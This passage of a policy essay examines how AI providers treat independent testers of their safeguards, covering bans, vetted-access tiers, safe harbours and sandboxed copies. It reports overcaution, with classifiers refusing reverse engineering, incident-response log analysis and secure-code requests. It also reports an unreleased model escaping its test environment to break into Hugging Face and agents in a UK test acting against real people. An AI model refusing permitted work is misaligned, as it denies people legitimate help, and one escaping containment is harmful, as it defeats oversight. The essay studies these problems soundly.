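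The email's contents are known only from log4j's screenshot, and only log4j's word supports the claim that they never used OpenAI's services to look for malicious vulnerabilities or write exploits. OpenAI's position on reverse engineering is easier to confirm because one of its engineers, Tarun Gogineni, explained it publicly. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Gogineni as saying that these blocks "are mostly accidental" and that nothing forbids reverse engineering with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

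Other Codex users reported warnings or restrictions after they reverse engineered hardware or their own code, and users of Anthropic's Claude Code ran into refusals. Some of these users were trying to revive devices that no longer worked or remove surveillance advertising from televisions. Koebler thinks the AI companies are protecting the manufacturers. In OpenAI's case, the restoration of log4j's account fits Gogineni's explanation better. At least one of Anthropic's restrictions was deliberate, since 凤凰网 reports that the company has confirmed blocking people from using Claude Code to clone games.

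These cases matter to people who test AI models' safeguards, although none of the people involved were doing that. The same systems are used to decide whose accounts to close, and a tester's requests look more suspicious than a television owner's.

A post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, comes from an even less likely suspect, a cybersecurity recruiter who had asked ChatGPT to screen résumés for offensive security jobs. OpenAI closed the account for cyber abuse and, the recruiter says, rejected the appeal with a form letter. This too is one person's version of events, and OpenAI may know something that the post leaves out.

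In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Public attention may have helped log4j supply that context. If so, a researcher with few followers could wait much longer than 11 days.

### Fable 5's safety margin

A strict safeguard classifier can interrupt anyone's work, whereas bans affect relatively few honest people. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are harmless, and calls this buffer a "safety margin". For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model and expected users to find this frustrating.

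The margin exists because harmful and harmless security requests overlap. A provider has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it, and a stricter setting catches more of both kinds. Suppose that a model receives 10,000 honest security requests a day and 100 harmful ones:

| Safety margin | Harmful requests that get through | Honest requests blocked | Extra honest requests blocked for each extra harmful one |
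|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 200 | – |
| Medium | 3 | 1,000 | About 114 |
| Large | 1 | 4,000 | 1,500 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical, because the harmful requests caught last are the ones that look most like honest work. Blocking 1,500 honest requests might be worthwhile to stop an attack on a hospital, but not to stop a nuisance. Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so many users get a worse answer instead of none.

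The margin also reduces the damage from a jailbreak. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may receive answers only to the harmless requests inside the margin, and Anthropic thought that every jailbreak of Fable 5 known by the end of June was minor in this way. A tester who reports one may therefore have bypassed the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block:

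| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk, with honest and harmful uses | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk, with honest and harmful uses | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a "large fraction" |
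| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering malware | Allow, though some mistakes are likely |

The second row includes much of security testers' professional work. Anthropic runs a programme for people who attack Fable 5, but it blocks the model from helping people find flaws in other companies' products.

Researchers noticed the effects as soon as the model came out in June. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that it refused anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic had warned at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

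A provider can later block fewer requests, as Anthropic did for biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the whole model's public release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier. In August tests of the new version, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model.

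The update mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The restrictions have therefore lasted longer for the specialists most likely to notice a dangerous answer.

### When permission doesn't help

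A professional tester normally has written permission from the system's owner, but the model can't verify this, and anyone can claim it. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) summarises interviews from a July 2026 TechCrunch article about such testers. Commercial models may refuse to analyse how someone could exploit a flaw even when the researcher has the owner's permission.

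Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that testers need exploits because a flaw that looks serious in the code may be impossible to reach in practice, or may appear only in a rare configuration. Often the only convincing test is to attack the flaw under controlled conditions, then repeat the attack after the repair. Companies that run bounty programmes, such as GitHub, also want a working demonstration, so a model that finds flaws but won't help demonstrate them could increase the number of weak reports they receive.

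Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted users looser safeguards, but people in the industry told TechCrunch that access remained unpredictable. The same request might get a detailed answer one day, a shorter one the next and a refusal another day. For people without such access, the models can be almost useless for security work. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task.

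Some researchers were less frustrated. They use AI only to explain unfamiliar code or write supporting tools, and look for the flaws themselves, so the filters hardly affect them. The interviews can't show which group is larger.

Refusals can also slow down people responding to a real attack. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team tried to use a leading model to analyse the attack logs, which contained thousands of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

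According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the refusals came from Claude Opus and Fable. Log analysis and incident response are on Anthropic's list of benign uses, so the classifiers blocked work that the company meant to allow. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and still finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. The refusals therefore did limited damage here, but a hospital with no spare computers or experience running models could have lost much more time.

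### Could deterrence backfire?

A stricter rule may drive away honest testers, who would report the flaws they find, without stopping attackers, who ignore the rules. Longpre and colleagues warn of this "mismatch", in which bans discourage testers from studying the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose that testers and attackers are all looking for the same jailbreak, that each person is equally likely to find it first, and that the provider blocks it as soon as a tester reports it. Then

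```
chance that an attacker finds it first = attackers ÷ (attackers + testers)
```

With 100 attackers and 100 independent testers, the chance is 50%. Suppose a new rule drives away 40 of these testers but only five attackers. The provider might also have 50 paid testers, whom the rule doesn't affect.

| Invented case | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No paid testers, rule stops 5 attackers | 50% | 61% |
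| 50 paid testers, rule stops 5 attackers | 40% | 46% |
| 50 paid testers, rule stops 40 attackers | 40% | 35% |

On this measure, a rule backfires if it removes a larger share of the testers than of the attackers. Paid testers reduce this effect because they keep working regardless of the rule. The calculation leaves out differences in skill, which could matter more than the number of people in each group. It also omits one benefit of the rule, that the jailbreak takes longer to find when fewer people are searching for it.

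Bans probably remove a larger share of good-faith testers than of attackers. Southen had to keep paying for new accounts, while the proxy networks that served distillers routinely replaced banned ones. But an amateur attacker may give up as easily as a student researcher, and nobody seems to have measured how many testers and attackers a particular rule drives away.

The available figures don't show the drop in reports that we might expect if bans and refusals were silencing testers on a large scale. GitHub receives more reports than it wants, academics publish plenty of work on prompt security, and Gray Swan's contests attracted many participants. But the number of unauthorised testers who report jailbreaks could have fallen without affecting these totals, since the contest participants had permission, many of GitHub's reports were poor, and academic interest in AI has grown enormously.

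There is better evidence that people are moving to open-weight models. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that much safety research focused on Meta's Llama 2, partly because researchers could run it themselves and no company could close their accounts. In 2026, Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told TechCrunch that American companies' restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models. Koebler describes hobbyists making the same switch after bans and refusals over reverse engineering.

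The researchers who chose Llama 2 were testing the model itself. By choosing it, they gave less attention to the closed models that most people use and to the classifiers and account checks that exist only on a provider's own service. Some of what they learned may still have applied to other models, since many attacks work on several.

Hugging Face and the hobbyists were using models as tools. When such users switch to another model, the original provider loses customers and the users may get weaker help, but the number of people testing that provider's safeguards doesn't necessarily change. Much of the recent evidence for the backfire argument involves users like these, so it is weaker than it first appears.

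People also have other reasons to switch to local models. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the vulnerability company Crowdfense, said his colleagues prefer them for finding and exploiting flaws because the material stays under their control. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so they might use local models even if a hosted one never refused. Hugging Face also valued keeping its data and passwords on its own systems. Lawfare points out that vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models, so they give up less by switching.

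Refusals affect attackers as well as defenders. Cisco Talos, a security research group, overstates the difference when it claims that only defenders incur a "safety penalty", its term for the time they lose to refusals. An attacker who uses Fable 5 meets the same classifiers, and one who switches to an open-weight model accepts the same loss of quality as Hugging Face did. Attackers have an advantage because they are willing to steal a key or use a jailbreak, which most defenders won't do.

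The evidence suggests that strict rules and refusals have changed which models some honest people use. It doesn't show that providers receive fewer useful reports or that attackers now find more jailbreaks first. The argument that these measures backfire is plausible, but its most important part hasn't been tested.

### Can paid testers replace independent ones?

Losing independent testers would matter less if paid or official ones found most of the serious flaws anyway, and several well-known cases suggest they do. The UK AI Security Institute ran its automated search on accounts exempt from bans, and researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, found the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension.

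Selected testers can also spend more time testing than most volunteers. Anthropic's outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5. An anonymous hobbyist who tests for an afternoon is unlikely to find something they missed, although a lucky idea sometimes makes that possible.

The public record probably exaggerates the share of flaws that official testers find. Official testers can report a flaw without risking their accounts, and the company often confirms it. Suppose that official and independent testers each find ten serious flaws, but fear of a ban keeps the independent testers from reporting eight of theirs. The record would then show twelve flaws, ten of them from official testers. A company that looked only at this record might decide it could safely ban independent testers.

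Selecting testers in advance can also exclude people who would find flaws. At least one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers came from the February 2025 contest, which anyone could enter, so Anthropic didn't have to know beforehand who would succeed. The winners were paid, so the case doesn't show that unpaid testing works better.

Official testers also tend to look for the problems the company asks them to find. OpenAI's biology programme pays for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer a fixed set of questions, and Midjourney probably would not have hired Southen to prove that its product copied films. Independent academic researchers have found that safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data, and that people can extract training data from deployed models. Longpre and colleagues also complain that companies' access programmes seem to favour people who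 already know someone at the company.

How much a provider loses by scaring off independent testers depends on what it already tests. Anthropic and OpenAI pay many skilled people to look for weapons-related jailbreaks, so losing a few volunteers may make little difference. The loss is likely to be greater for less common languages, for embarrassing flaws such as plagiarism, and at companies that do little outside testing.

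## Can good-faith testers be let in without letting attackers in?

A provider that wants more independent testing can promise not to punish careful testers, or it can check who they are and give them special access. Attackers may try to use either route. A provider loses little protection by giving up the threat of a lawsuit, because most attackers are anonymous and ignore it. It could lose much more by giving up bans or safeguard classifiers, which make an attacker's search slower and more expensive.

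### Two promises to testers

Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbours, one legal and one technical. Under the legal one, a company promises, "We will not threaten or bring any legal action" against people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It treats their testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and waives any terms of use that forbid it. If someone else sues a tester, the company makes it known that the tester acted in good faith.

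Companies sometimes describe testing as hacking. Stanford HAI gives the example of the *New York Times*, which examined ChatGPT's behaviour while preparing a lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI tried to get the lawsuit dismissed, it argued that this research was hacking.

Under the technical safe harbour, the company promises "all reasonable efforts to not penalize" accounts used for good-faith research. It offers a clear way to appeal, ideally with independent reviewers, and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. Stanford HAI also proposes protecting vetted researchers from rate limits that interfere with their tests.

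In return, testers promise to test only the systems the company has listed, avoid harming users or reading their data, and report flaws promptly. They also promise to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A provider can waive only its own claims, so it can't protect a tester from prosecutors. Asking a model for certain images is a crime in some places, even as part of a test. A provider also can't give permission to plant a prompt injection on someone else's website. A tester would need to use their own page or ask the site's owner.

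### Judging what testers did or who they are

Most access programmes check people before they start. Under a safe harbour, testers need no advance approval, and their good faith is judged only if there is a dispute. An unknown student who followed the rules would qualify, but selling the jailbreak would disqualify even a famous researcher.

Reviewing only the testers who appeal a suspension can also take less work than checking everyone in advance. Suppose 5,000 people want to test a model in a year and each review takes an hour. Checking them all in advance takes 5,000 hours. If the provider's monitoring suspends 10% of them and all 500 appeal, reviewing those appeals takes 500 hours, plus time for any appeals from attackers.

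Testers bear more of the risk, however. They start work without knowing whether the company will accept their conduct, and if it suspends them, they lose their accounts until someone hears their appeal. Longpre and colleagues therefore object to policies under which the company alone decides who acted in good faith. They also sketch a system in which researchers register their plans in advance. A dated plan would help an honest tester win an appeal, and an attacker who filed one would give the company a name and a description of the attack.

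Longpre and colleagues argue that safe harbours wouldn't help attackers, whose conduct would disqualify them from protection. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less so for bans, which can interrupt a search before the attacker finds anything. If a provider waits to see whether someone reports a jailbreak, attackers get the same extra time as good-faith testers. Longpre and colleagues accept that a technical safe harbour may need some review in advance, or at least when the provider suspends an account.

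### Who has promised what

Several developers already offered partial protection when Longpre and colleagues made their proposal, but no leading developer seems to have adopted both promises in full since then.

In January 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne published standard wording that companies can adopt to protect good-faith researchers. HackerOne (2026) presented it as a way to remove legal ambiguity that slows AI research. The wording covers research on behaviour specific to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and ways past a model's safeguards. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to the wording, explains that a company shouldn't decide on its own whether someone acted in good faith, and can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

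HackerOne's older safe harbour, for traditional security research, is on by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. A company could adopt it and still leave its main chatbot out of scope, because adoption doesn't add any products to a programme. The AI safe harbour also concerns legal action, and the guide doesn't mention account suspensions, which are the more common problem for testers.

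GitHub goes a little further in its bounty rules. It promises not to take civil or criminal action over "accidental or good faith violations" or report them to the police, and it gives researchers a limited exemption from its site policies. It also asks permission before giving a researcher's name to another affected company. AI providers could copy most of this without a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests they publish explicit permission to test, set up channels for reporting many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate.

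The European Union has the most detailed promise on suspensions. Companies can voluntarily use its code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign the chapter agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results.

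Evaluators have to meet five conditions. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase a serious risk. A working universal jailbreak for weapons questions would probably qualify.

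The code also requires companies to give an "adequate number" of these evaluators free access to their most capable model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. Each company sets its own criteria for selecting evaluators but must publish them. The promise seems to protect the evaluators a company has chosen, and probably doesn't help a stranger who starts testing from an ordinary account.

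American law still doesn't fully protect good-faith testers. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA, and CyberScoop notes that HackerOne meant its AI wording to build on that policy. But a charging policy guides prosecutors and doesn't stop a company from suing. It also covers only security research, which may not include testing a model for discrimination or fake intimate images. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the Copyright Office's 2024 decision helped jailbreakers but didn't create an exemption for such testing. In Britain, where the Computer Misuse Act depends on consent, a provider's written permission could be a tester's best protection.

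### What vetted users get

Under vetted access, a provider checks a person or organisation, then relaxes some safeguards for them or exempts them from bans. Anthropic did this by hand for its weapons classifiers in 2025. It looked at whether an organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and had good security, and let those with a real business need use models without the classifiers.

Anthropic initially gave narrower access to its strongest hacking models. It shared Mythos through Project Glasswing, which grew to about 200 organisations, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*. In October 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations that pass its cybersecurity checks. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized.

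OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak Trusted Access, with two tiers, Blue and Red. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The table shows the arrangements in late 2026, except for the first row, which dates from May 2025.

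| Access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Records | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, classifier exemption | Customers with a legitimate business need | Models without the weapons classifiers | Anthropic monitors use | No published target |
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Retained, with few exceptions | Two days |
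| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Retained, with few exceptions | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Retained, with few exceptions | No target; reviewed with the US government |
| OpenAI, Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | Fewer refusals on some models | No zero-retention contract by default | No target in OpenAI's guide |
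| OpenAI, Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and specialised hacking models | No zero-retention contract by default | No target in OpenAI's guide |

Anthropic and OpenAI give quite different access to individuals who pass their checks. Anthropic's Defense tier includes Mythos 5.2 but not help with developing exploits. According to OpenAI, Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher can therefore pass OpenAI's checks and still get the same refusals as everyone else on the model they most want to use.

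None of these tiers is designed for people who want to test the safeguards. Anthropic's programme changes only its cybersecurity safeguards, and the usage policy still applies in full. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to systems the user owns or has permission to test. Someone who wants to know how easily an ordinary customer could jailbreak Claude needs the ordinary safeguards switched on and an assurance that Anthropic won't ban them for trying.

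The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its automated search on accounts exempt from bans, with the classifiers still on. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025, OpenAI also gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring systems. Such access helps testers work out whether the model or a classifier stopped an attack. The companies have published little about what they log on testers' accounts or how quickly they approve them.

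Researcher programmes are less predictable. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that applicants might never hear back. Bounty programmes can be selective for practical reasons too. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says the company limited the programme to invited testers so that staff could give them prompt feedback.

### When the approved tester is an attacker

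Attackers already pose as researchers in their prompts, so some will probably do the same on an application form. OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it relies on combining them with its other safeguards.

How strict the checks should be depends on what they unlock. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 20 of whom are attackers. The provider rejects 80% of the attackers and, by mistake, 10% of the honest applicants:

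```
attackers approved      = 20 × 0.20  = 4
honest testers approved = 980 × 0.90 = 882
honest testers rejected = 980 × 0.10 = 98
```

If approval only exempts people from bans, each of the four attackers still has to find a jailbreak. In the earlier invented example with expensive accounts, the exemption would save each of them $15,000 and 250 hours, but the provider can watch 886 people much more closely than millions of customers. If approval switches off the classifiers, the attackers hardly need to search, and four might be far too many. A provider could therefore offer ban exemptions fairly widely and keep unfiltered models for a much smaller group.

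Identity checks also raise the penalty for misuse, because an approved attacker has given the provider a name or a company registration, and perhaps a photograph of a passport. This should worry an amateur who used their own documents, but a state-backed group can use a front company with real staff and a plausible website.

An attacker can also steal an honest tester's access. Justin Beals, founder of the security company Strike Graph, warned that organisations with access to powerful hacking models could become targets themselves, according to Techzine. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic judged that attackers were unlikely to succeed with false applications or stolen keys, because it vets trusted customers, requires good security from them and watches for leaked keys. The report doesn't include a test of the vetting, such as submitting fake applications to see how many are approved.

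Anthropic has since tightened the rules for verified cybersecurity users. Until December 15, 2026, Defense users can use API keys that expire within seven days, and after that date they can't use API keys at all. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates described earlier used one stolen key for about three weeks. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random point in its life has 3.5 days on average before it expires.

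Such rules don't help if a thief takes over an employee's computer and uses the access from there. Anthropic therefore also requires phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks for the higher tiers. A bank can easily meet these requirements, but a three-person testing firm may struggle to.

### Companies choosing their critics

A company that decides who may test its models can leave out the people most likely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues' wording forbids a company from limiting research because it is "against the interests of our company". Few companies would admit to this, and a rejected applicant usually can't prove it. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers may also hold back because they hope to work for these companies one day.

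Even a government institute can lose access. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the institute was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos before release. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that, by September 2026, the company had apparently withheld a later version. Whatever the reason, a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has cause to be careful about criticising it.

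Anthropic can withdraw a verified user's access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A provider that suspects an attack needs to act quickly, so suspending access first is reasonable. But the same company then decides whether its suspicion was correct, an arrangement that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024.

Other rules exclude people without being meant to silence them. Individuals can't apply for either company's higher tier, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year and have two testers with offensive security certifications to get Anthropic's Red Team tier. Those certifications are harder to afford in Nairobi than in New York.

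An applicant's location can also matter. Anthropic considers their legal environment, the risk that a government could force them to hand over access, and whether they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are sensible for a model that can break into computers, but applying them to people who only want to test the safeguards would exclude many of those best placed to find weaknesses in how the safeguards handle less common languages.

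More open rules would also let in more good-faith testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that thousands of people are willing to evaluate AI systems, far more than any company employs or hires for the purpose. A company that approves a few hundred organisations will miss most of these people.

### Letting someone else do the checking

Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, charities or public bodies choose which researchers get access. Each partner would get its own API keys, so the provider could trace misuse to the partner responsible. They propose starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers. The University of Michigan played a similar role for Meta, acting as the intermediary for independent research on social media data.

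This should reduce favouritism, since a university has little reason to protect an AI company's reputation. But if the whole university could lose access because of one student's misuse, administrators may reject unusual projects and people they don't know. The provider also still chooses its partners, so it could pick the friendliest ones. Longpre and colleagues recommend including international universities and non-profits such as EleutherAI to make that harder.

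Attackers would look for the least careful partner. If 50 organisations can each approve testers, an attacker needs to fool only one of them. The provider could limit the damage by letting each new partner approve only a few testers, then more once the partner has a good record. It could also exempt these testers from bans but leave the classifiers on, which would make each mistaken approval less serious.

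Anthropic already relies partly on outsiders' judgements. A testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with an accreditation from a body such as CREST, which certifies security testers, or with public credit for finding a software flaw. An accreditation shows that the firm exists and is competent, and Anthropic then makes the final decision. A similar scheme for AI testers could accept a record of confirmed jailbreak reports, which would let a talented hobbyist qualify without being affiliated with a university or employer.

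### Attacking a copy

A company can also build a separate copy of its agent for people to attack. The copy has the same model, instructions, tools and safeguards as the real one, but its customers are invented, its emails aren't delivered and its payments move no money. Testers can plant as many injections as they like without harming anyone. Everyone using the copy is there to test it, so the company doesn't have to guess who is probing and can switch off bans.

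A shop that lets testers probe its customer-service bot could still get into trouble with the model's provider. The provider sees a sudden burst of jailbreak attempts from the shop's account and may warn or suspend it. To avoid this, the shop would need the provider to exempt the test account, which is another form of vetted access.

Results from a copy apply to the real agent only if the two match. In its 2025 public contest, Anthropic tested different classifiers from the ones it later deployed. The deployed ones were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned in its report that they might be less robust than the contest suggested. A company that updates its agent every week has to update the copy too, or testers will spend their time on flaws that no longer exist.

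The copy also has to be sealed off. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (MLex, 2026) reports that the institute changed its testing procedures as a result. An agent that testers are trying to hijack could do similar damage if its tools can still reach the internet.

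A public copy would be useful practice for anyone planning an attack. In the earlier invented example, practising elsewhere cut an attacker's bill for replacement accounts from $15,000 to $600. A copy without bans allows the same kind of practice, and it resembles the target more closely than any other model.

In exchange, the company sees every attempt. If it reads the logs promptly, it can patch a jailbreak before the attacker who perfected it uses it on the live agent. An unmonitored public copy would mostly help attackers. A company without staff to monitor the copy should probably admit only testers vetted by the company or a trusted partner, and keep the newest defences off the copy until they are running on the live agent.

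### How the options compare

The ratings below are judgements. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guide reports how many approved users the company later removed for misuse, which would be the best measure of how many attackers get in.

| Option | Protection for testers | Opening for attackers | Independence from the company | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour | Good against the company's lawsuits, none against bans | Small, since few attackers fear a lawsuit | High if the company isn't the only judge of good faith | Low |
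| Technical safe harbour with appeals | Good if appeals are fast | Moderate, since attackers may keep accounts for longer | High if outsiders hear appeals | Moderate |
| Ban exemption, company chooses | Good for those chosen | Moderate, since the classifiers stay on | Low | Moderate |
| Looser safeguards, company chooses | Fewer refusals, but no permission to test the safeguards | Large if an attacker gets approved or steals access | Low | High |
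| Ban exemption, third party chooses | Good for people a partner will accept | Moderate, and depends on the least careful partner | Fairly high | Moderate, and partly borne by partners |
| Isolated copy for checked testers | Good, but only on the copy | Small if the copy is sealed off | Depends on who does the checking | High |
| Isolated copy open to everyone | Good, but only on the copy | Large unless staff watch the logs and patch quickly | High | Highest |
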